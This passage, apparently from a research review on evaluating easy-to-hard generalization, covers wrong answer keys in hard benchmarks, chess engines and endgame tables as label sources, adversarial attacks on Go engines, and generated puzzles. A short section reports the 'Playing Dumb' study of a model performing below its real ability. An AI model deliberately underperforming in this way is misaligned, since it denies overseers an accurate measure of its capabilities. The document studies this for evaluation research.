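Suppose writers submit 1,000 questions and 50 have wrong keys. Assume for simplicity that models always fail those 50. If the models solve 60% of the 950 sound questions, they fail the other 380. The test makers keep 430 questions, of which 12% have wrong keys. If the models solve 90% of the sound questions, only 95 of those survive, and wrong keys make up 34% of the test. In general,

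$$\text{share wrong after selection} = \frac{e}{e+(1-e)(1-s)}$$

where e is the share of submitted questions with wrong keys and s is the share of sound questions that the models solve. The writers are equally careful in both cases. The test gets worse only because the models got better, and at 98% solved, 72% of the surviving keys would be wrong.

Models do sometimes match a wrong key, by luck or by making the same mistake as its author. If they matched 15% of wrong keys, the 34% would fall to 31%, so the simplification makes little difference. Zhai and colleagues found that models scored between 8% and 20% on the edited questions when graded against the original keys. Some of those edits may only have tidied the wording, so the real rate of matching wrong keys could be lower.

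Humanity's Last Exam used this kind of filter. Contributors tested questions on leading models before submitting them, as the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium explain in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models could not answer. If 5% of those attempts had wrong keys and all of them passed the filter, the 13,000 would include 3,500 wrong keys, or 27%. This estimate treats each attempt as a separate question, but some may have been revisions, because contributors could change a question and try again.

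The rule for multiple-choice questions, which make up 24% of the test, was probably worse. A question passed if the models did worse on average than random guessing. On a sound question that is too hard for them, models that guess should score about as well as chance, so many such questions would not pass. If the key is wrong, models that can solve the question choose the correct answer every time and score zero. The rule therefore favors questions with wrong keys over sound questions that are hard.

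Human reviewers then reduced the 13,000 questions to 6,000 candidates, and the public set of 2,500 was drawn from those. But according to Phan and colleagues, reviewers did not have to check a full solution if that would take more than five minutes. Contributors could win up to $5,000 for a question, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper. These rewards gave contributors good reason to find questions that models failed, and they could easily do so by accident if their answer key was wrong.

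A finished test has the same problem when researchers pick out its hardest questions. When difficulty is ranked by models' results, as in Kordi and colleagues' work, the top tier may have many more wrong keys than the rest of the test. The questions that the best model still fails are also suspect. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected Tier 4 of FrontierMath, which works out to five failures among the 41 private problems. If two of the remaining keys were wrong, they could account for two of those failures.

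### What wrong keys do to a validation result

Suppose a method answers 90% of hard questions correctly, but the answer key is wrong on 20% of the questions. If the method's mistakes are unrelated to the key's and never match them, it gets credit for 90% of the questions with correct keyed answers, which is 72% of the test. Researchers would think it fails on 28% of the questions, when it fails on 10%. Even a perfect method would score 80%.

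Researchers can correct for this by dividing the score by the share of correct keys, but they need to know that share. A method that scored 60% on the chemistry and biology questions of Humanity's Last Exam would have a true accuracy of 73% if 18% of the keys were wrong and 85% if 29% were, which is a large range for a test meant to decide whether a method works.

Wrong keys can also make a method seem to fail as problems get harder. If 2% of the keys are wrong in an easy tier and 20% in a hard one, a method that is 90% accurate in both will score 88% and 72%. The drop looks like poor easy-to-hard generalization, but it comes entirely from the wrong keys.

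The gap recovered is less sensitive to errors of this kind, because they shrink all three accuracies by the same factor, which cancels out. This stops working if the ceiling model learns from the same annotators who wrote the test key, because they may have made the same mistakes in both places, for example through a shared misconception. The ceiling model then learns those mistakes and gets credit for them in the test. The table compares a ceiling model trained on correct labels with an otherwise equally able one that has learned to repeat half of the wrong keys.

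| | True accuracy | Score on a key that is 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Weak baseline | 60% | 48% |
| Easy-to-hard method | 80% | 64% |
| Ceiling trained on correct labels | 90% | 72% |
| Ceiling trained on the annotators' labels | 81% | 82% |

With the first ceiling, the method recovers 0.67 of the gap whichever column one uses. With the second, it recovers 0.95 of the gap but appears to recover only 0.47. It is almost as accurate as the ceiling model but looks much worse because it didn't learn the annotators' mistakes.

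Errors in an answer key can also raise a method's score, because a model may have learned the same misconception as the annotators from its training text and have its wrong answer marked correct. One question in Humanity's Last Exam asked how long an opened single-dose ampule of medicine remains usable in a sterile environment. The answer in the key was one hour. FutureHouse and an independent expert read the official US standard as requiring immediate use, and traced the likely mistake to a misleading slide in a presentation. AI research tools often found the same slide and also answered one hour.

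A method that scores higher than the share of correct answers in the key must be repeating some of the key's errors. If 20% of the answers are wrong, for example, any score above 80% is a warning sign. A method with a lower score may also be repeating errors.

### Using models to find the errors

Models can help with audits like these by attempting every question many times. Experts can then start with the questions where strong models agree with each other but not with the key. The danger is that the audit uses the models' judgement to correct the test that is meant to measure that judgement.

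Suppose a test has 200 wrong keys, and the models make the same mistake as the key on 40 of them. If experts examine only the questions where the models disagree with the key, they can correct at most 160, and the models still get credit for their wrong answers on the other 40. Experts might also be persuaded by a model's wrong answer and replace a correct key with it. Both errors inflate the models' scores, so a rise in scores after an audit is weak evidence that the new keys are right.

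Zhai and colleagues also found that models' stated confidence matched their accuracy much better after the repairs, and they take the link between confidence and faulty questions as evidence that the repairs were effective. Correcting real errors would have this effect, but so would changing the keys to match the models' confident answers. The team works at Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among those tested. One of these, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, gained 8.2 points, no more than its competitors, so there is no sign that the repairs favored it.

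Human review helps most when experts also check questions where the models agree with the key. Zhai and colleagues had specialists judge every question and did not treat agreement between models as proof. For a large test, checking a random sample of the agreed answers would take less work and give an estimate of how many shared mistakes remain. Ideally, reviewers should work out an answer before seeing the model's. Otherwise, experts outside their narrow specialty could be misled by it, as Bowman and colleagues' participants were.

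In the FrontierMath audit, the share of faulty problems rose from about a third in the May notice to 42% in the corrected version. The human reviewers therefore probably did more than discard false alarms, though the additional errors may have come from the AI-assisted review, which was still under way in May.

In FutureHouse's audit, Crow searched for papers that bore on each answer, and a specialist could read the same papers and decide whether they contradicted the key. This is a better safeguard than asking a model which answer it prefers, because experts can check published evidence without relying on the model's opinion. However, an agent can miss papers that support one side, and the literature may be wrong. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse released a smaller set of vetted questions after the audit.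 Since the company's own tools helped choose them, a high score by those tools on that set would be weaker evidence of ability than a high score by an unrelated system.

Formal checks offer the strongest protection where they are possible. A computer can test a formula on small cases, as with the geometry question, no matter who suggested it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) goes further and needs no answer key. It presents 68 mathematical problems, written in Lean and still open in August 2026, for AI systems to prove or disprove. People still have to check that each Lean statement means what mathematicians intended, and a mistake there would be like a badly worded question.

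## Superhuman narrow systems as a source of labels

Experts can write an answer key only for problems they can solve. In a few domains, a machine gives better answers than any person, so researchers can use its answers as the key. Chess is the clearest case, and *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) dates definitive superhuman play to 2005 at the latest. A *label oracle* is a system that researchers trust to give answers beyond human ability. They can train a model on problems that people judge well, then use the oracle's answers to score it on problems that people get wrong.

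### Tables, engines and predictors

The most reliable oracle is an endgame table, which lists the outcome of every chess position with up to a certain number of pieces, assuming both sides play perfectly. As Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) explain in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, a program builds the table backward from positions where the game is over. A position is won for the player to move if any move leads to a position lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent. The program applies these two rules until it can settle no more positions, and the rest are draws. Because the program estimates nothing, the table is exact apart from programming errors. Public tables cover positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings.

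Chess engines such as Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero can evaluate any position by looking ahead through possible moves and using a neural network to estimate who is winning. They are far stronger than any person, but according to a presentation from the University of Alberta (2024), no human or computer has worked out perfect play in openings and middle games. In one position discussed in *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), the evaluations of Stockfish 11 and Stockfish 12 differ by 0.79 pawns, enough to change the expected result. Such differences could affect the answer key for Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025), a test of 100 positions that treats Stockfish's preferred moves as correct, and Epoch AI can't verify which version it used.

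Where tables exist, researchers can count an engine's mistakes. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, gave Leela about 20.6 million positions with four pieces. Using its network alone, it threw away a win or a draw 47,581 times. With 400 simulations of look-ahead per move, it did so 714 times, or about once in 29,000 positions. Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, found that without look-ahead, both engines' networks made mistakes in 1% to 2% of positions. Some were surprisingly basic. In endings with a queen and rook against a single pawn, 87% of Stockfish's mistakes came when it was already attacking the pawn, a situation human players usually exploit.

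*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) treats engines as accurate enough to evaluate language models, without calling them ground truth. That is reasonable when the model makes far more mistakes than the engine, but riskier when the test consists of positions where the engine and grandmasters disagree. Suppose that, out of 1,000 positions, the engine is wrong on 1 and grandmasters are wrong on 20 others. They disagree on those 21 positions, and the engine's label is wrong for 1 of them, or nearly 5% of the test.

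Scientific predictors are a less reliable source. AlphaFold, for example, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence, which nobody can do by eye. Laboratories can measure the structure, and the organizers of CASP, a regular competition for such programs, collect predictions before the measurements become public. The measurements serve as the answer key, but a prediction for a structure that no laboratory has measured is an unconfirmed label. Proof checkers can also reliably check proofs that people cannot follow, but someone has to supply the proof.

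### A test that crosses the human limit

A full test of an easy-to-hard method could use chess endgames as follows:

1. Researchers collect positions covered by an endgame table and record whether each is a win, a draw or a loss.
2. Players of many strengths judge the same positions. Each position's difficulty is the rating at which half of the players judge it correctly.
3. A model trains only on positions that ordinary players judge well, for example those with a difficulty below 1600.
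4. The researchers test the model on positions of increasing difficulty, ending with those that most grandmasters misjudge.
5. A second model of the same design trains on positions of every difficulty and takes the same test.

Evaluators can look for a sharp drop in accuracy at the human limit. Suppose the first model's accuracy falls by four points with each step in difficulty up to grandmaster level, then by twenty points at the next step. If the second model shows no such drop, the cause is probably training only on easy positions. If both models show it, the last group of positions may just be harder for this kind of network.

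No published study appears to have run this whole design. Anderson and colleagues came closest to the human half of it. They took 24.6 million moves from online amateur games and 880,000 from tournaments between the world's strongest players, all in positions with at most six pieces. They counted a move as a blunder if the table showed that it worsened the player's outcome. A simple formula fitted the results fairly well:

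$$\text{blunder rate} = \frac{\beta}{c-(c-1)\beta}$$

Here β is the share of legal moves that are blunders, and c is how many times more likely a player is to choose any given sound move than any given blunder. The best-fitting c was about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the tournament players. If 90% of legal moves are blunders, the formula gives blunder rates of 38% for the amateurs and 8% for the tournament players.

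So even the best players get some of these positions wrong. But the test needs positions that most of them get wrong, and those must be much rarer. Finding them would probably require showing grandmasters the same positions, because many exact positions appear too rarely in the tournament data to estimate an error rate. The amateur moves also came from games with three minutes per player, so some blunders may reflect haste rather than misjudgment. Anderson and colleagues also found a few common positions in which stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones.

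The human limit is hard to estimate from a small sample of players. Epoch AI gave five players 20 puzzles each. Players rated 2400 and 2035 tied for the best score, 75%, while a player rated 2265 scored 50%. With 20 puzzles, a score of 75% has a standard error of about ten percentage points.

The machine half of the design has also been only partly carried out. The easy-to-hard chess experiment by Burns and colleagues tested models on puzzles rated above 2000, which many strong players can solve.

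### Models that outplay their sources

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model that learns only by imitation can play chess better than the people it imitates. They trained small language models on the moves and results of online games, without giving them the rules. Each model's training data included only games by players rated below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. They rated each model by having it play 300 games against weakened versions of Stockfish. The models with caps of 1000 and 1300 reached about 1500, but the model with a cap of 1500 did not play better than the people it imitated.

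The explanation is a kind of majority vote. Suppose every player in the data chooses a good move 40% of the time. The other 60% of the time, half the players make blunder A and the other half make blunder B. A model that copies this mixture plays the good move 40% of the time and each blunder 30% of the time, so it is no better than the players. Temperature controls how strongly a model favors its most likely move. A temperature of τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.1, the model plays the good move 90% of the time.

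Zhang and colleagues got their best results at a temperature of 0.001. For the model with a cap of 1000, the share of moves matching Stockfish's first choice rose from 23% with ordinary sampling to 30%. They suspect that the model with a cap of 1500 gained nothing because stronger players' moves were less varied, leaving fewer scattered mistakes to cancel out. Zhang and Malach (2024), in a blog post also called *Transcendence*, mention that Maia 1, an earlier model trained on players rated 1100 to 1200, consistently played at around 1500.

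These models beat their teachers, but 1500 is roughly the rating of an average player, so the experiment did not approach the limit of human skill. A majority vote would also fail on the positions that matter most for the full design. If most grandmasters misjudge a position in the same way, lowering the temperature makes the model choose the wrong answer more often. Zhang and colleagues say explicitly that their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) adds two other ways a model can outperform its sources, selecting the right specialist and combining knowledge from several experts, but its framework does not cover discovering new skills.

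A model may also be more capable than its play suggests. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender et al., 2026) studied Maia-2, which predicts the move a player of a given rating would make, on positions where it blunders when imitating weak players but finds the best move when imitating strong ones. When imitating players in the lowest rating band, it found the best move 14.4% of the time. Retraining only the final layer, which converts the network's internal state into a move, raised this to 82.8% on new positions. This is good evidence that a model can play below its ability. However, Maia-2 had also learned from strong players, and it could already solve the positions at its highest rating setting.

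### Engine labels in tests of oversight

Recent studies have used engines to examine how well people or weak models can supervise stronger ones. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) used a small language model that solved only 6.9% of a set of Lichess puzzles. A classifier was trained on labeled puzzles to predict from the small model's internal activations which of its answers were right. A larger model was then trained only on the answers the classifier selected. The larger model solved 44.1% of the test puzzles, compared with 39.9% when trained on the same number of answers from the answer key.

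About 5% of the trusted answers disagreed with the key. When the researchers checked these with Stockfish, many were stronger than the keyed moves, and 66% led to checkmate. Without the engine, these answers would have looked like errors. Replacing them with the keyed moves lowered the larger model's score only to 43.6%, so most of the benefit came from choosing good puzzles to train on. This is a strong result for weak supervision, but the classifier needed labels from the same collection of puzzles, and the researchers did not separate puzzles within human ability from those beyond it.

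Overseers of a superhuman system may also have to rely on its explanations. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) uses engines to score explanations of why one move is better than another. The score measures whether the ideas in an explanation also distinguish good positions from bad ones in continuations the model has not seen. In chess, the paper's method raised Claude Fable 5's score from 3.1% with a direct prompt to 29.6%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 6.2% to 20.5%.

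A superhuman chess engine can evaluate moves, but its analysis does not settle every claim about them. In *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026), four players rated 1800 to 2200 checked 50 claims from AI chess commentary with access to engine analysis. Agreement between pairs of players ranged from 73% to 91% of the claims.

### Teaching grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to raise the limit of human ability. They studied AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. They searched its internal activations for directions associated with particular plans, and kept those that carried information absent from human games and that another network could learn to use. Then they picked positions to illustrate each idea.

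Four top grandmasters each worked through 36 to 48 of these puzzles in three phases: before, during and after seeing AlphaZero's choices. All four improved at finding its moves. In one position, AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup on the queenside, although the position seems to call for an attack with the rook on the kingside.

The study suggests that people can learn at least some superhuman chess knowledge, though it was small and practice may account for some of the improvement. The score measured agreement with AlphaZero, and there was no endgame table to confirm that AlphaZero's moves were best. If people can learn such ideas, grandmasters may be able to solve positions in a few years that none of them can solve today, so researchers would need to collect new human judgments each time they ran the full design.

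### Blind spots and inherited errors

Superhuman Go engines can still fail badly. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go engine, by leading it to build a group of stones that looped around and connected to itself, then capturing the whole group. A human player could easily have saved the group.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defenses. KataGo's developer had already added looped positions to its training, but a newly trained attacker still won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo used 65,536 steps of search per move. The second defense was nine rounds of training against successive attackers. Another new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, then won 81% of games when the defender used 512 steps of search,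 still a superhuman level. Switching to a different type of neural network also failed. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because an engine that plays only against itself may rarely explore looped positions.

KataGo would be an excellent source of labels for ordinary positions but a poor one for looped groups, and its overall strength would not reveal the difference. Rare positions cause errors in simpler games too. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) checked a version of AlphaZero on every legal position in tic-tac-toe. It played optimally, but its estimates of who was winning were worst in positions it had seldom or never visited. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) found contradictions in Leela's evaluations without known correct values to compare them against. Positions that defeat grandmasters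 are likely to include unusual ones, so an engine's error rate on ordinary games may be far lower than its error rate on this test.

Models can also inherit an engine's mistakes. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes strong chess networks that were trained to imitate a slower, stronger engine and play with almost no look-ahead. If the same engine supplies both the training labels and the test key, the errors a model copies from it are marked correct. Using a second engine for the key helps, but perhaps less than expected, since the weakness with looped groups was widespread among Go engines. It is safest to take the test key from an endgame table.

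### A narrow test of a general claim

A method's success in chess would be weak evidence that it works on most target problems. Chess has fixed rules, everything relevant is visible on the board, and a game can end in only three ways. Deciding whether a new AI system is safe to release has none of these properties. People may also fail for different reasons. Grandmasters probably misjudge many endgames because they cannot calculate far enough, whereas experts in other fields may lack the right concept or share a false belief.

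But a narrow test can refute a general claim. A chess model trained only on positions that ordinary players judge well, but accurate on positions that grandmasters misjudge, would refute the claim that a method trained on labels people can check must stop working at the limit of human ability because it has no training data beyond that limit. AlphaZero is not a counterexample, because the rules of chess determined the correct result of every training game, however strong its play became, so it never had to extend easy labels to harder problems.

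A break in accuracy at the human limit would be less conclusive, since another model or training method might avoid it. If there were no break, a skeptic could still argue that human ability is a barrier for tasks without clear rules, and board games can't test that claim.

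## Hard problems built around a known answer

Engines and endgame tables exist for only a few games. For many other kinds of problem, researchers can get an exact answer key by building the problems themselves. They can work backwards from an answer, enlarge a puzzle that a computer program can solve, or withhold from the solver something they know.

### Working backwards, scaling up and hiding information

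A *planted answer* is an answer the maker chooses first and then builds a problem around. For example, multiplying the primes 89 and 97 gives 8,633. Someone given only the product who tries dividing it by each prime in turn will fail 23 times before reaching 89. If the primes have 500 digits each, a computer can still multiply them instantly, but nobody has published a practical way for ordinary computers to recover them from the product.

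Integration problems can be built in a similar way. Differentiating x² sin x follows a fixed rule and gives 2x sin x + x² cos x. Integrating the result is harder, because the solver has to spot which rule to reverse. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) uses this method in its collection of 400 problem generators, so its program never has to compute an integral. A good checker accepts any correct answer, not just the planted one, since x² sin x + 7 has the same derivative. Planting an answer guarantees that the label is correct, but the problem may still be easy. For example, if a number to be factored is the product of two primes and one of them is 3, the solver finds it on the second trial division.

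Researchers can also build hard problems by enlarging a task that a program solves reliably. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (Lin, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) uses planning problems such as making a salad. Preparing the vegetables takes 30 minutes, making the dressing takes 10, and combining and serving them takes 5. With enough cooks, the first two steps can happen at the same time, so the shortest possible time is 35 minutes. In general, the answer is the total time of the longest chain of steps that must happen in order. A short program can find that chain even when there are three hundred steps, while a model that cannot run code has to work it out in writing.

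Hiding information works well for logic puzzles. In knights-and-knaves puzzles, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose the maker decides that Ann is a knight and Bob is a knave, and shows the solver only their statements. Ann says that Bob is a knave, and Bob says that they are both knaves. If Bob were a knight, his statement would be true and he would be a knave, which is impossible. So Bob is a knave, his statement is false, and Ann must be a knight. Without Bob's statement there would be a second solution, in which Ann is a knave and Bob is a knight. The maker therefore has to check that only one solution fits the clues, or accept every solution that does.

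Sudoku generators hide cells of a completed grid, and *DART* (2026) treats a grid with 50% of its cells hidden as harder than one with 30% hidden. *TRON* (2026) applies the idea to pictures, using 520 generators that each draw images from stored descriptions. The solver has to work from the image.

### Exact labels, fresh problems and a ranking by size

These designs avoid most of the trouble with experts' answer keys. The labels come from arithmetic or a program, so they should be as reliable for the hardest problems as for the easiest. A bug in the generator can still spoil thousands of problems, although one fix corrects them all. Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo (2026), in *Reasoning Core*, check their generated problems with theorem provers, planning software and computer algebra, but warn that a small fraction may still be wrong, for instance because the wording does not match the formal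 problem.

Generators can also produce new problems on demand, so a model cannot have memorized the answers. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) offers more than 100 generators covering algebra, logic, graphs and common games. However, *Frontier Learning* (2026) notes that developers increasingly use such problems to train models. Zeng and colleagues' training system raises the difficulty whenever a model gets at least 90% of the problems at the current level right. A model trained this way may have already practiced on large instances, which would inflate its results much as memorized answers do.

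Size can also give a firmer ranking of difficulty than school grade or human opinion. Zeng and colleagues design their levels so that any solver who can handle a harder level can handle the easier ones. For example, a model that can sort any list of eleven numbers can sort any list of ten, by adding a number smaller than all the others and dropping it afterwards. Unlike the Rasch rankings of Kordi and colleagues, this ordering needs no test results. However, it doesn't show how much harder each level is, and not every problem generator has such an ordering. *ArgGYM* (2026), which generates problems about conflicting arguments, describes its fifteen settings as increasing in structural richness rather than calibrated difficulty. When Lacombe and colleagues tested GPT-5, it failed more often at the harder setting on most tasks, but not all.

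Problem makers can also change one factor at a time. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player can push boxes onto targets but cannot pull them. They trained a Qwen model on a 6×6 grid with one box, then enlarged the grid, added a second box, or did both. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce example solutions. In reinforcement learning, it makes its own attempts and receives a reward for successful ones.

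| Training on 6×6, one box | 6×6, one box | 10×10, one box | 6×6, two boxes | 10×10, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, moves only | 98% | 64% | 35% | 19% |
| Supervised, worked reasoning and varied instructions | 100% | 74% | 58% | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 34% | 36% | 10% |

Adding a second box lowered both supervised models' scores more than enlarging the grid did. Testing on a single set of "hard" puzzles would not have shown this difference. The figures are probably a little too high, because Lin, Sang and colleagues chose which version of each model to report by its average score on tests that included the harder puzzles. The results also don't show whether this kind of difficulty resembles that of real target problems.

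### Training on small instances and testing on large ones

In an early experiment, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023, *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*) trained a reward model to choose the better of two answers to easy Raven matrices, puzzles in which a grid of shapes has one piece missing. The model scored 75% on much harder matrices, where guessing would score 50%. The paper describes this figure in one place as accuracy and in another as a share of the accuracy reached after training on the hard puzzles themselves. The two readings probably differ little, because training directly on the target task brought accuracy close to 100% for most of the paper's tasks.

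More recent experiments measured accuracy at each size. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) generated arithmetic word problems in which each step uses the result of the one before. They trained models by reinforcement learning on problems with one to five steps and tested them on problems with up to eighteen. The table gives the results for two Llama models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters.

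| Steps | 1B, before training | 1B, after | 3B, before training | 3B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39% | 90% | 75% | 98% |
| 10 | 5% | 60% | 62% | 94% |
| 11 to 18 | 3% | 27% | 44% | 87% |

The 3B model's result is impressive because the model had labels only for problems less than half as long as those in the last row. Qwen3-1.7B, a stronger model, had less to gain. It already solved 69% of the longest problems, and training raised this to 75%. Presenting the training problems in order of difficulty made no consistent difference for any model.

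Supervised fine-tuning did worse, and on some tasks it left models less accurate on large puzzles than they had been before training. One such task was knights-and-knaves puzzles, with three to six characters in training and seven to ten in the test. Lin, Sang and colleagues argue that such failures often result from the training examples. In a card game where the player combines four numbers to make 24, their Qwen model trained on answers alone scored 61% with four cards and 0% with five. When trained on examples with worked reasoning and varied instructions, it scored 96% and 29%, slightly better than with reinforcement learning.

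That cannot be the whole explanation, because Mordig and colleagues also used worked solutions. So did He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, and their supervised model still got much worse beyond the training sizes. Their worked solutions came from fixed templates, whereas Lin, Sang and colleagues collected theirs from another language model trained on the task by reinforcement learning. Model-written reasoning may carry over better than templated reasoning, but nobody in these studies compared the two directly.

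The content of the small problems also matters. A study by He and colleagues had models carry out operations on lists, trees and other data structures. For example, a model might have to start with [1, 2, 3], insert 4 at position 2, delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3] when positions are counted from zero. The models were trained on problems of size 5 to 10 and tested on sizes up to 30. Training on single operations barely improved performance on long sequences, while training on short sequences improved performance on both single operations and long sequences. On the most complicated task, the models performed nearly perfectly on single operations, but those trained only on single operations soon fell to almost zero on the full task.

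*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) found the same pattern with chains of four functions. Reinforcement learning on single functions raised accuracy on these chains from about 5% to 15%, while training on chains of three raised it to 43%. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained on linked pairs of questions solved 69% of problems that linked three, compared with 40% after training on ordinary questions. Short versions of the whole task therefore seem to make better easy problems than its separate parts.

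Size may not be the only thing that makes a problem hard. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a game in which a model combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Training carried over to games with more numbers, but the model remained weaker on expressions with most of their nesting on the right than on other expressions of equal depth.

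Changing how a problem is written can hurt a model's performance more than making the problem larger. Lin, Hofmann and colleagues trained Qwen models on 802 small planning problems, then tested them on larger ones in the same format. Every training method except supervised fine-tuning on bare answers improved accuracy on the larger problems. They also wrote the same problems in three formats: ordinary language, a graph and computer code. When they trained a model on one format and tested it on another, accuracy mostly stayed about the same or fell, though it improved for a few combinations.

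In one word problem, the shortest time to buy headphones is 34 minutes if two steps overlap. A model trained only on graphs added up all the steps and answered 44. It had learned to find the longest chain in a graph but did not use that method when the problem was written in words. Success on larger problems in the training format is therefore weak evidence that a model can solve target problems that also look different.

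### Why a model fails on large instances

If accuracy drops on large problems, the easy-to-hard method may have failed to generalize. But the model may also lack the capability to solve them, or it may run out of space to write its answer.

The output limit is easy to overlook. Lin, Hofmann and colleagues set it at 6,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model writes one at a time). If each step of a solution takes 150 tokens, the model has room for 40 steps and will fail every 50-step problem, however well it has learned the method. The same issue is part of a dispute over whether reasoning models collapse on large puzzles. Answers that stop midway suggest that the model hit the limit, but a longer limit does not always help. One of the planning models kept repeating the same line and then gave a wrong answer.

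Some decline is normal even if the model has learned the right procedure, because each extra step is another chance to make a mistake. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the answer, its accuracy on n steps is

$$P(\text{correct}) = p^n$$

If p is 0.99, accuracy is 90% for 10 steps and 74% for 30. Under this formula, doubling the number of steps squares the accuracy. In Mordig and colleagues' experiment, the 3B model scored 98% on five steps, so it should score 96% on ten. It scored 94%, so accumulated small mistakes could explain much of the decline. The 1B model scored 90% on five steps and should score 81% on ten, but it scored only 60%, so something else also went wrong.

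A model may also fail to use a capability it has. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) built 40 generators of mathematics problems for *OMEGA* and found that the accuracy of the leading models of mid-2025 fell to near zero at the highest complexity. Some models reached the right answer early and then abandoned it, and others avoided long calculations. Reinforcement learning on the simpler problems helped with medium ones but added little on the most complex.

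To separate these causes, researchers can train a second copy of the model on labeled large problems, which gives the ceiling in the gap recovered formula, and set the same output limit for both copies. Suppose the copy trained on small problems scores 30% on large ones. If the second copy scores 90%, the model can solve large problems within the limit, and the method failed to generalize. If the second copy also scores about 30%, the model or the limit is the more likely cause, and researchers can test both copies again with a longer limit to find out which. This control is easy to run here because the generator supplies labels at every size. Mordig and colleagues trained only on the smaller sizes, so we can't tell from their results whether 27% on the longest problems is a failure to generalize or close to the best a 1B model can do.

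Clymer and colleagues used a control of this kind and found that training on hard problems can teach a model a new skill instead of revealing one it already had. A small LLaMA model scored 99% on hard puzzles about ranking objects, which they considered suspiciously good, so they limited the control to 650 training examples. Without such a limit, the control may exaggerate how much existing ability the easy labels failed to bring out.

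The control can also score too low. Reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to reward, and a model that starts on the largest problems may never succeed. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning did not improve performance on problems with three to five parts when the model had only seen the parts separately. The same training helped substantially after the model had seen some two-part examples. Training the control on small problems first and working up to the largest, with labels at every size, makes it less likely that a bad start will be mistaken for a missing capability.

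## Does constructed difficulty resemble real difficulty

Making a generated problem larger usually makes it harder, but many problems are hard for reasons other than size. A method that works on long puzzles may still fail on target problems that need rare knowledge or a new idea. How much we can learn from a constructed test therefore depends on which kinds of difficulty it contains.

### Six parts of difficulty

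The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to rebuild the stack on another peg, moving one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 32,767 for 15 disks, but none of those moves needs planning. On odd-numbered moves, the player moves the smallest disk to the next peg, always going around in the same direction. On even-numbered moves, the player makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is.

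An open research question is hard in other ways. In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured a limit on how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that an OpenAI model had disproved the conjecture. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the model did it in one shot.

| What can make a problem hard | 15-disk Tower of Hanoi | Erdős's conjecture before May 2026 |
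|---|---|---|
| Length of the solution | 32,767 moves | Unknown in advance |
| Size of the search | A simple rule gives every move | Endless possible approaches, with few clues to which would work |
| Rare knowledge | The method is in textbooks | Possibly results from distant fields |
| A new concept | None | Possibly |
| Vagueness of the question | None | None |
| Difficulty of checking | A short program can replay the moves | Nine outside mathematicians checked the proof |

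Adding a sixteenth disk to the Tower of Hanoi would double the number of moves and change nothing else in the table. Some generators do better; hiding more cells of a Sudoku, for example, enlarges the search. But a size setting can't create a need for a concept that nobody has yet, because whoever wrote the generator already knew how to make and mark the problems. Generated problems are also easy to check by design, whereas many problems are targets for these methods because nobody can check the answers.

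### The dispute over reasoning collapse

The best-known argument about constructed difficulty began in June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that leading models broke down on puzzles above a certain size. They used the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row swap sides by sliding or jumping. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. Blocks World involves rearranging stacks of blocks. A simulator checked every move, and each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size.

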